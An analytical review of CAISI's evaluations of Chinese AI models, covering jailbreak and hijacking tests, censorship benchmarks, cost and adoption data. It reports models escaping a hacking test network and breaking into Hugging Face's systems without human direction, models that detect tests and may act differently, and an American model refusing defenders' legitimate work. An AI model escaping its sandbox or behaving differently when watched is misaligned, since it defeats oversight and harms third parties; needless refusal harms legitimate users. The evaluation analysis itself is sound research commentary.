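On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models and gave more detail, with and without jailbreaks. It complied less often than the other Chinese models. As with hacking, jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

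CAISI measured whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed wrong answer would therefore count against a model as much as a detailed correct one. The results show that GLM-5.2 has weaker barriers than the American models, which matters because it cannot be withdrawn, but they don't establish that it would help anyone make a biological weapon. To test that, CAISI would need experts to check the answers and compare them with what a search engine provides.

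### Provider filters and altered weights

In these tests, CAISI left the American providers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models, to match what users of each would get. When GPT-5.5 refuses a biology question, the refusal may therefore come from a filter rather than the model.

In 2025, gpt-oss helped separate differences between the models themselves from the effects of filters, because it was an American model that CAISI could host without filters. CAISI improved the attacks for its 2026 security and safeguard tests, but all the American models in those tests were closed-weight, so the tests lacked the comparison that had made the earlier results interpretable. Including gpt-oss or a newer American open-weight model would be a simple way to restore that comparison.

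Testing GLM-5.2 behind a filter would also be useful. Hartford pointed out that anyone building a product on an open-weight model can add a freely available guard model to screen requests and answers. A careful company would do this, and it can't tell from CAISI's results how safe its product would be.

A more basic objection is that testing an open-weight model's refusals is nearly pointless because users can remove them. This is mostly true for serious criminal groups, but refusals still matter for people who lack the skill or patience to remove them, and for anyone using a hosted version they can't change.

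The objection doesn't apply to the hijacking tests, because the user is the victim of a hijacking and has every reason to keep the safeguard that a jailbreaker wants to defeat. Someone running an email agent on GLM-5.2 won't deliberately make it more obedient to strangers. For open-weight models, the hijacking results are therefore more useful than the jailbreak results. Unfortunately, CAISI's page on DeepSeek V4 Pro omitted them, and the Kimi K3 assessment did not cover hijacking.

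### When refusals hurt defenders

CAISI's charts treat a lower compliance rate as better. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why that can be wrong.

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with its usual filters off and the models' refusals reduced. The models got out of the test network and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Matsuoka recounts that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, and that no human had directed the individual steps. During the attack, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because an American one had refused to help.

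The attacking models were American and had fewer restrictions than the American model available to the defenders. Someone investigating a break-in may need to show a model malicious code and ask what it does, and a filter can easily misclassify that as an attacker's request. A model that never refuses exploit work is therefore valuable to investigators as well as criminals.

This one incident doesn't establish that weaker safeguards are better overall. American companies can also give vetted defenders a less restricted model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But these arrangements only help organisations that have joined before the attack begins.

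CAISI's 30 malicious questions are mostly unambiguous, since no legitimate defender would state a criminal purpose. Its exploit tasks could come from attackers or defenders, so GLM-5.2's failure to refuse any of the ten could count as a missing safeguard or as a useful feature. CAISI could make the results more informative by adding plainly defensive requests and reporting how often each model wrongly refuses them. A model that refuses most criminals and few defenders would then look better than one that refuses everyone.

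### Models that notice they are being tested

Neo Research found in June 2026 that Chinese models now detect when someone is testing them. This threatens refusal tests more than most others, because a model that recognizes a prompt as probably a test can easily refuse a request it would otherwise have answered, while recognizing a test doesn't enable it to solve a hard mathematics problem.

CAISI's malicious questions seem particularly easy to recognise as tests, because real criminals rarely say that they are criminals. If GLM-5.2 recognised them and behaved better as a result, it would comply with harmful requests more often in ordinary use than CAISI found. The hijacking results could be too favourable for the same reason, since the invented office and its emails may not look much like real ones.

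On the other hand, a model that classifies an exploit task as a benchmark might reasonably infer that nobody will get hurt, and do work it would refuse in a real attack. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals in ten tasks might then make its safeguards look weaker than they are.

A model can also notice a test without changing its behaviour, and American models may notice tests too. The finding is a reason to trust all these refusal rates less, but it doesn't show which country's models the tests favour.

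Hosting the models itself keeps CAISI's questions away from the developers, but a model could still infer from a prompt that it is being tested. Hosting also helps CAISI investigate this, because models such as R1 and GLM-5.2 write out their reasoning before they answer, and CAISI can read all of it on its own servers. It could count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, and compare refusal rates in those runs with the rest. A low count would be only mildly reassuring, because a model may infer that it is being tested without writing so. CAISI could then rewrite the scenarios to look more like real use and see whether the refusals disappear.

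## Tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives

The 2025 evaluation also covered political content. NIST announced that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the American reference models. The rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

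### How the score works

CAISI built the test itself because no standard test of CCP censorship existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that the test had 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. CAISI ran it in both English and Chinese. In its announcement, NIST credits academic institutions and other federal agencies with helping to build CAISI's private benchmarks but doesn't identify who wrote or labelled the narratives.

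*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), a study of internal differences between models, includes a question of this kind: "Does Taiwan exist as a sovereign nation?" In a test like CAISI's, that question would come with a list of CCP talking points, perhaps including a claim that Taiwan has always belonged to China. CAISI scores a model by the average percentage of talking points it aligns with. A model that repeats one of four talking points in its answer scores 25% on that question.

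The same average can therefore result from quite different behaviour. If every question has five talking points, a model could score 5% by repeating one of them in a quarter of its answers, or all five in one answer out of 20. NIST had counted narratives, but news reports referred to responses instead. Ticong described V3.1's rates as shares of responses, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) wrote of four times as many misleading responses.

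Another difficulty is that a model that declines to discuss Tiananmen Square repeats no talking points, so under CAISI's definition it would presumably score zero and look uncensored. The test could therefore miss a lot of censorship. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused 30–60% of the time and the Western ones 0–3%. CAISI would do better to report refusals separately.

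### What the ratio hides

V3.1's rate was about twice the American models' rate in English and four to six times their rate in Chinese. NIST's "four times" figure covers all three DeepSeek models, including R1-0528, which CAISI later called the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

If each of the 190 questions were pass or fail, V3.1's 5% would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so its English score might differ from the American models' scores only by chance, though its Chinese score clearly differs by more than that. An American reader who saw only the ratio would probably have assumed that the problem was just as bad in English.

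### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI ran the test again on Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, adding Spanish and Arabic. The model aligned with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in the other two languages. R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese but higher in English.

Kimi K2 Thinking scored 26% and V3.1 scored 12%, but CAISI had added questions and talking points since September and warned that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. The new questions may have been more sensitive, so the scores don't establish that Kimi K2 Thinking was twice as censored.

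The difference between languages doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a single test. Kimi K2 Thinking's rate was nearly four times as high in Chinese as in English. iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models* suggested a smaller effect when it described DeepSeek's behaviour as consistent across both languages.

CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in English, where it scored 7%. That seems fair, but in September NIST had been much harsher about a set of results that included V3.1's score of 5%.

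CAISI does not appear to have explained why it left the test out of its 2026 reports. The omission is unsurprising for Kimi K3, which it tested only on hacking, but harder to understand for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, since CAISI had already written the political questions.

### The Vals AI study

By October 2026 the best recent evidence came from Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the company put hundreds of open-ended questions to Chinese, American and other models. Some questions asked for facts, others for opinions or judgements about what governments should do.

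Vals AI scored each model's "pro-China lean" from −1 to +1. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, sides with government authority, or describes the Chinese government positively "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective". This measure is broader than CAISI's because an answer can lean towards China without containing a false claim. Mixed answers score zero, and readers can choose whether to count a refusal as zero, count it as fully pro-China or exclude it.

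The Chinese models' responses varied considerably. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the evidence as extensive. DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions.

The study's main chart appears to rank 25 models, with DeepSeek R1 as the most pro-China and the American model Grok 4.7 as the least. If so, a South Korean model leaned further towards China than four of the ten Chinese models, and three American models leaned further towards China than the Chinese model MiMo V2.6 Pro. Kimi K3, which CAISI has not tested for political content, was the fourth most pro-China.

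CAISI's and Vals AI's results agree most clearly on the effect of language. Vals AI, which also tested Traditional Chinese, found that most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and that the differences were much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Both evaluators also found that American models sometimes repeat CCP positions, and both put a version of DeepSeek's R1 at or near the top for doing so. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) similarly concluded, from separate data collected by the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released up to then.

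#### Effects of context

Vals AI also tested models in different settings, which CAISI's published results do not cover. Models generally leaned less toward China when told they were working inside a company in the United States. Chinese models apparently also leaned less toward China when run as coding agents. An American business that builds a product on GLM-5.3 might therefore see less of this behaviour than a test that asks questions without context would suggest.

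In some routine tasks, models also inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. OpenAI's newest image model did this too. Users may not notice such terms in a formatted list of countries, though they would probably notice an evasive answer about Tiananmen Square.

Forcing models to answer yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, and the models reasoned much more about what answer the tester expected. Open-ended questions were therefore a good choice by CAISI.

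### Why published rates differ so much

Other tests produce figures that look far worse than CAISI's. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. The models gave balanced answers 17–41% of the time, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026).

This is compatible with CAISI's figure of 5–26%. Aleph Alpha counted an answer as a failure if the model refused, changed the subject or repeated official doctrine, while CAISI counted how many listed talking points an answer contained. An evasive answer could fail Aleph Alpha's test without containing any of CAISI's talking points.

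The choice of questions also affects what a test can show. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward, and told it to pick aspects that were "likely censored in China". This is a sensible way to find censorship, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

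Informal tests are even less reliable. The Internet Governance Project and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news, both tested R1 in late January 2025 and got very different results. The Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek Says Xi Jinping Is a Dictator* (2025) reported that the model contradicted official Chinese positions on several sensitive topics, and called the difference between the two tests "puzzling". A fixed set of 190 questions with a fixed scoring rule is an improvement on such tests.

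### Whether this is safety research

The first argument for the test is that there was a real difference to measure. Several groups, using different questions and scoring rules, have found that Chinese models favour Beijing's positions more than American models do, so the basic finding doesn't depend on CAISI's judgement.

Chinese law also helps explain the behaviour. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, explains that rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and refuse content that "subverts state power". Companies must register public AI products and pass a security assessment before launch.

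This weakens one of Hartford's objections, that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives. Hartford is partly right. Ozerov cites a 2026 study by Waight and colleagues, who found that models tend to describe a country with little press freedom more favourably in that country's own language, and Ozerov's own results show the effect in American models too. But training data alone doesn't easily explain why R1-0528 was more tightly controlled than the R1 DeepSeek had released four months earlier. DeepSeek probably changed something in the later training.

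Remler goes too far in claiming that ideological alignment "is deepening with every new model". R1, the oldest Chinese model in Ozerov's chart, appears to be the most pro-China.

#### Effects on users

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reported that Airbnb and Uber use Alibaba's Qwen, and that the model does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. Few people would ask either company about the protests, so the direct harm is probably small. Cyril Gorlla, who runs the AI company CTGT and has been in touch with US officials, said the officials worry more that heavy use of Chinese models could gradually move American opinion towards Beijing's worldview. Neither CAISI nor Vals AI measured whether the answers change people's opinions.

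There is also disagreement about whether the censorship survives when a company adapts a model. CTGT trained a new model on DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers and compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the censorship did not carry over. When asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model described "internment-type facilities".

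The Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Guided Intelligence*. Its tests consistently showed that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the official guidance.

Both could be right, because CTGT passed on only the DeepSeek model's answers, whereas a developer who builds directly on a Chinese model keeps its weights and whatever DeepSeek or Alibaba trained into them. Vals AI's results for adapted Qwen models fall in between, since some leaned less towards China but the original lean could still appear. CTGT also tested only one pair of models. For now, a business that modifies a Chinese model should test the result rather than assume that the censorship has gone.

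#### Links to security

Two lines of research connect political bias in a chatbot's answers to AI safety, which usually deals with other subjects, such as help with weapons or loss of control.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, reports that mentioning topics the CCP probably considers sensitive in programming tasks made R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. If the normal rate were 20%, for example, it would rise to as much as 30%. The flaws could be a side effect of political training, and the result doesn't show that anyone planted them. But they would harm even users with no interest in Chinese politics.

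The other line of research uses censorship to study concealment. Safety researchers want methods for getting a model to reveal something it knows but has learned to hide, and they usually have to train models to hide information in order to test those methods. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses Chinese models that are already censored.

Public weights also let researchers look inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* found an internal pattern of activity linked to Chinese government alignment in versions of R1 and Qwen3. The researchers then strengthened or weakened this pattern during answers to 30 political questions to test whether it caused the censorship. CAISI has the weights and could do similar work.

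CAISI's narrative test measured models' answers about China. The results are useful to buyers and to a government worried about foreign influence, but they contribute little to safety research. The test was part of CAISI's job because the White House had told CAISI to do it, but that doesn't settle whether it was science.

#### Who decides what is misleading

A more serious objection is that a US government office was judging which claims about a rival government are misleading. For example, the United States and most other countries do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. An answer that mentions this is correct, even though Chinese officials also point it out. Careless labelling could count such a true statement as propaganda, which might account for some of the American models' 2–3%.

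Independent studies partly answer this objection. They support the finding that Chinese models lean further towards Beijing, but they can't confirm the factor of four, which depends on CAISI's list of talking points. Vals AI is more open about its standard, saying that it judges answers from a Western liberal-democratic viewpoint. NIST called the narratives "inaccurate", a stronger claim that requires evidence against each one. Readers could check that claim if CAISI published the full list with this evidence.

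Remler criticises China for treating political control as safety, and notes that its 2025 AI safety framework lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. CAISI's test is awkwardly similar. It is far milder, because CAISI only measures answers and publishes the results, while Chinese regulators can keep a model off the market. Still, an office that wants to keep political control separate from safety should be careful about presenting political answers as a security shortcoming.

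#### The missing test of American positions

Hartford also complained that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias. CAISI asked the American models the same questions about China, but it has published no equivalent test on, for example, the US government's false claims in 2003 about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The lack of such a test doesn't make the DeepSeek results less valid, but readers can't tell whether repeating 5% of a government's doubtful claims is unusual, or whether American models repeat the US government's doubtful claims as often.

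The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has shown that a test can treat the United States and China alike. For *Hawkish AI?*, its researchers gave American, Chinese and French models more than 400 international crisis scenarios and recorded how aggressive their advice was. DeepSeek-V3 was more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, but similar to Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. Every model recommended more aggressive policies to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. If the researchers had tested only DeepSeek, this difference would have looked like a Chinese bias.

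## Cost comparisons and download counts

CAISI has compared the cost of Chinese and American models twice. In September 2025 it found that an American model was cheaper than DeepSeek's best one. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's new model was cheaper than the closest American one on most benchmarks. These results are useful, although they depend heavily on which American model CAISI picks. CAISI has also reported how often people download Chinese models, but those figures are much weaker evidence.

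### How CAISI compares cost

AI companies usually charge by the token, but a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes ten pages of reasoning where another model writes two. CAISI therefore estimates what it costs to complete a task.

For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI first looked for an American model of similar ability. It ruled out those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. For each benchmark, it then took the tasks that both models had solved and calculated the average cost of solving one, using the developers' own prices:

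| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Cached input is text that the company's servers have already stored, such as the history that an agent rereads at every step.

Suppose both models fix the same software bug, each using 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of cached input and 50,000 of output (invented counts). V4 Pro costs $0.174 + $0.029 + $0.174, or about $0.38. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.075 + $0.150 + $0.225, or $0.45. V4 Pro is 16% cheaper, even though its new input costs more than twice as much.

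In practice the models won't use the same number of tokens. Output accounts for almost the whole cost of a mathematics question, and V4 Pro's output price is 23% lower than GPT-5.4 mini's. But if V4 Pro produced 82% more output tokens, it would cost 41% more.

The cost of agent tasks depends heavily on how much of the input is charged at the cached rate. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers, so it had no bill from DeepSeek and must have estimated that amount. Its page on V4 Pro doesn't explain how. If 200,000 of the 2 million cached tokens in the example counted as new input for both models, V4 Pro would cost $0.72 and GPT-5.4 mini about $0.59, making V4 Pro 23% more expensive instead of 16% cheaper.

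### The two results

In 2025 one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, according to NIST. Axios identified the American model as GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek's model therefore cost about 54% more (1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.54). MeriTalk (2025), a news site covering government technology, incorrectly reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more.

In 2026, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. It is hard to say how far DeepSeek's position had improved, because CAISI gave no overall average this time, used fewer benchmarks, and compared DeepSeek with a different OpenAI model.

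In 2026, CAISI listed as a key finding that V4 Pro was more cost efficient than other models of similar capability. This is evidence against the charge that CAISI publishes only results that flatter American companies, since it could have dropped the cost comparison as it dropped the hijacking tests. The result is more impressive because V4 Pro beat the most cost-competitive American model CAISI could find.

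Still, this is only one result, and publishing it did CAISI little harm. DeepSeek's prices are public, so customers could have learned that the model was cheap without the comparison. The page's main finding was still that V4 Pro was eight months behind.

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 did not compare costs. A comparison might well have favoured Z.ai, since Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But CAISI had also left cost out of its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its published cost comparisons have favoured each country once, so there is no real pattern of CAISI reporting cost only when American models win.

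### Problems with the cost method

The result of a cost comparison can depend on the choice of reference model. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of a Hugging Face report, gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5. At $4.40, GLM-5.2 is 91% cheaper than Fable 5 but only 2% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini.

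Both comparisons are valid, but for different tasks. GLM-5.2 beat Fable 5 in a test of web page design, so using it for that job brings the larger saving. For a task that GPT-5.4 mini can also do, GLM-5.2 saves hardly anything on output.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for another US government body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, states that Chinese laboratories charge far less than their global competitors for high-end products. CAISI had compared DeepSeek's best model with one of OpenAI's small ones, which helps explain why it described Chinese prices so differently.

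CAISI's filter is defensible because a sensible buyer looks for the cheapest model that can do the job. But CAISI looked for cheaper options only among American models. DeepSeek also offers V4 Flash, which is smaller than V4 Pro and would be good enough for some buyers.

#### Failed attempts

Comparing only tasks that both models solve keeps a model that gives up immediately from looking cheap, but it leaves out the cost of failures, which customers also pay. If a model solves one task in three, at $1 for each success and $3 for each failure, the customer pays $7 per solved task.

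This matters most on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the set of hacking puzzles. Each model solved about 32% of the tasks, so the cost comparison leaves out at least two thirds of the benchmark, including the hard puzzles on which an agent might use up its whole budget and fail. CAISI could also publish the total cost of all attempts.

#### Self-hosting

List prices also don't apply to someone who downloads V4 Pro and runs it on their own computers, who pays for chips, electricity and staff instead. Their cost per task depends on how busy the chips are, and could range from very low if they are always in use to very high if they sit idle most of the day.

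Price may not be the main reason to use an open-weight model. Stanford HAI points out that developers can adapt one while keeping ownership of their data environments. GPT-5.4 mini doesn't offer that, so a hospital that must keep records on its own servers would learn little from CAISI's cost comparison. An American open-weight model such as gpt-oss would be a better reference for that hospital.

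CAISI's 2025 security results apply to self-hosted copies of DeepSeek's models, but its 2026 cost figures apply to customers of DeepSeek's own service. CAISI must know roughly what it paid to run V4 Pro on rented chips, and publishing that figure would be a useful first step toward estimating the cost of self-hosting.

#### The two missing benchmarks

CAISI left PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 out of the 2026 comparison. PortBench gives partial credit for the share of hidden test cases a program passes, so it has no clear set of tasks that both models solved, and CAISI's method could not yet handle partial credit. CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with the GPT-5.4 mini run.

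Both reasons are believable, and the omissions don't change the main result. Even if GPT-5.4 mini had been cheaper on both omitted benchmarks, V4 Pro would still have been cheaper on five of the nine. The larger problem is that only two of the remaining seven benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified and CTF-Archive-Diamond, involve long agent tasks. The other five consist of science and mathematics questions, which are a poor guide to the cost of running a coding agent.

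### Downloads of DeepSeek's models

NIST announced in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models on model-sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, to nearly 11 times the earlier number. DeepSeek was much less widely known before it released R1 that January, and percentage growth is larger when the starting number is small. For example, a developer that went from 1 million downloads to 11 million would have grown by 1,000%, while one that went from 50 million to 60 million would have gained the same 10 million downloads but grown by 20%.

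The announcement gives no absolute numbers and doesn't make clear whether the figure compares monthly downloads or running totals, which can never fall. NIST said in the same announcement that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in adoption, which is compatible with fast growth from a low base.

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model. One company might download a model's weights once and serve the model to a million customers, while a software developer's automated tests might download the same weights fifty times a day. People who use DeepSeek's app or pay for its service don't download the weights.

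Copies made by third parties complicate the count further. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, had increased their share of downloads from 17% to 39%. If a hobbyist shrinks a DeepSeek model to fit on a laptop and uploads it, downloads of that version may count as the hobbyist's.

### What the Kimi K2 Thinking report added

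CAISI used a better measure for Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025. It compared each model's Hugging Face downloads one month after release, so older models didn't benefit from being available longer. Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

Those two figures imply that gpt-oss, an American company's open-weight model, had at least about twice as many downloads in its first month as R1. CAISI didn't point this out, but it is striking given that R1 had supposedly driven the adoption of Chinese models.

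Size probably explains part of the difference. Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters, too many to run on an ordinary computer, while the smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer figures, says that among models of known size, those with over 100 billion parameters account for 1% of historical downloads and those with under a billion account for 83%.

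Low download counts are therefore normal for a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, even if companies use it heavily through a hosting service. Most downloads are of models much smaller than the ones CAISI tests, so a country's share of all downloads is poor evidence about the tested models.

### More recent adoption data

Chinese models have clearly become more popular since CAISI's first report, but the size of their lead depends on the measure. The Decoder reported that Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly ahead of American developers. Another Decoder article put China's share at 44.2% for 2025, apparently counting only downloads in a model's first year. That count would exclude older models, many of them American, that people still download in large numbers. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese models accounted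 for 41% of Hugging Face downloads by August 2026.

OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, measures use more directly because it counts the tokens that pass through it. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported figures for the week ending 22 November.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads (The Decoder) | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
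| Downloads in a model's first year (The Decoder) | 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Tokens used by OpenRouter's top nine models (Yicai Global) | Week ending 22 November 2026 | 111 trillion | 19 trillion |

A year earlier, only one of OpenRouter's top nine models was Chinese. But Yicai Global notes that the platform's figures exclude usage through the developers' own services, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and self-hosted models. The figures also measure tokens rather than money, so if the American models cost about six times as much per token on average, customers spent roughly the same on each country's models.

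Consumer use may look different. RAND (2026), a research organisation, concluded in January that American models still dominated global use, probably because they came first and were more capable. That conclusion may already be out of date, because Quartz reported RAND's estimate that the Chinese share of traffic had risen from 3% to 13% in two months.

Counts of derivative models, which developers make by adapting an existing one, are also inconsistent. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its Qwen models had over 300,000 derivatives. More than three months later, Hugging Face reported over 170,000 in its autumn report, according to 凤凰网科技. The counts probably differ partly because some include everything tagged "Qwen", which nearly doubles the total by Quartz's figures.

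### Whether adoption is a safety question

The White House told CAISI to assess the adoption of foreign AI, so the office acted within its mandate. Whether the figures belong in the same report as hacking and hijacking tests depends on the risk.

Adoption matters for hijacking because the victims are the model's users. A model that follows planted instructions half the time is a much bigger problem if 10,000 businesses have connected it to their email than if ten have. Adoption matters much less for deliberate misuse, since a criminal needs only one copy.

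腾讯科技 reported that most of the American open models with over 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones. A company could buy an American product without knowing that it contains a Chinese model, along with any weakness that survived the adaptation. A survey of which Chinese models run inside American products, and what those products can access, would be valuable safety research, because neither can be learned from a 1,000% rise in downloads.

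Other figures belong in a market report. CAISI left downloads out of its GLM-5.2 assessment but included Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million and the rise in its stock market value from $7 billion to $65 billion. These figures are useful to an investor, or to someone like Luong who studies how wide adoption strengthens Chinese industry, but they don't help anyone judge whether GLM-5.2 is safe to use.

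Chinese officials also use download counts to measure who is ahead. 人民日报's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, cites a government ministry's figure of over 10 billion worldwide downloads of Chinese open models as evidence of Chinese leadership. It doesn't explain how the ministry counted them.

Cost is more relevant to a safety evaluation, at least for hacking. Axios reported, in an article on GLM-5.2, that security researchers were concerned about advanced hacking becoming dramatically cheaper. CAISI already had the records it needed to estimate how much each step towards a working exploit on ExploitBench would cost with GLM-5.2 and with GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 is half as good at writing exploits but costs a tenth as much per attempt, an attacker who can afford many attempts might prefer it.

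## Official statements, publication choices and political control

When NIST released the first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", but the CAISI report carried a notice that it was not asserting the superiority of any model. These statements, and the record of what CAISI continued to publish after officials reportedly told it to stop in June 2026, are evidence of what the people involved wanted from the tests, which can't be inferred from the scores alone.

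### Lutnick's statement and the report's caveats

NIST put Lutnick's statement near the top of its announcement. He called the work an "evaluation of American vs. adversary AI", described DeepSeek as "trailing far behind", and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's official task list used the word "adversary" before he did. His conclusion about foreign AI goes well beyond the evidence, because CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company and none from France's Mistral, for example. The American gpt-oss was also nearly as easy to hijack as DeepSeek's R1-0528, so the results didn't divide neatly by nationality.

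CAISI was far more careful in the report. According to MeriTalk, it wrote that by including a model it was not asserting "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". It also described the results as preliminary and warned that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

NIST has long attached similar notices to publications that name commercial products, so this one probably doesn't show the scientists quietly contradicting the minister. Taken literally, the notice is also hard to reconcile with the report, because a table in which one model solves far more hacking puzzles than another does show superiority on a specific task. The warning about method is more useful, but NIST left it out of the announcement, which is all that many people would have read.

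Lutnick called reliance on foreign AI dangerous, while NIST wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek's shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. But NIST also chose the headline "Finds Shortcomings and Risks" and wrote that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.

In the same announcement, NIST counted DeepSeek's low adoption as a failing and presented the rapid growth in its use as a concern. Counting low adoption as a failing is odd, because a safety evaluator should be glad that few people use an insecure model. Both positions make sense if the aim is to keep American companies ahead in the market.

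### Plainer wording in later reports

CAISI's later publications read much more like technical notes. In its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI warned readers not to compare the new censorship scores directly with the old ones. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", much milder wording than the earlier "dominates".

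The change is clearest in the summary of the GLM-5.2 results from July 2026. CAISI (2026) gave the summary a neutral title and opened by praising GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.2 helped with exploits and answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it also appeared "potentially more robust" against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models. NIST did not add a quotation from Lutnick or anyone else.

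The difference is partly because GLM-5.2 did better on security than DeepSeek's models had, and a better model should get a more favorable summary. Kimi K3 is a more useful comparison because the wording was restrained even though it performed far below the leading American models at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI listed ways their simulated company network was easier to attack than a real one. They also pointed out that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the attack before Kimi K3, which succeeded once. UK AISI's involvement may explain some of this restraint, but CAISI had written the GLM-5.2 summary without UK AISI.

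### How officials used the Kimi K3 results

Officials continued to present the results as a contest. InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 assessment and that David Sacks, Trump's former "AI czar", took up the argument on X. Sacks wrote that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American frontier models were still ahead, and further ahead counting models the laboratories had not yet released. He also credited Trump's light approach to regulation and predicted that the United States would keep winning as long as it didn't sabotage itself with unnecessary rules.

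The assessment can't support most of that. It covered only hacking, not general capability or the effects of regulation. Estimates of Kimi K3's general lag ranged from about six weeks to about six months. Sacks's argument that Kimi K3's low price was misleading came from the technology commentator Ben Thompson, not from CAISI.

Chris McGuire, interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), used the assessment more modestly, to check Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. Checking a developer's claims is a good use of a government test, although Moonshot's claim was about general performance.

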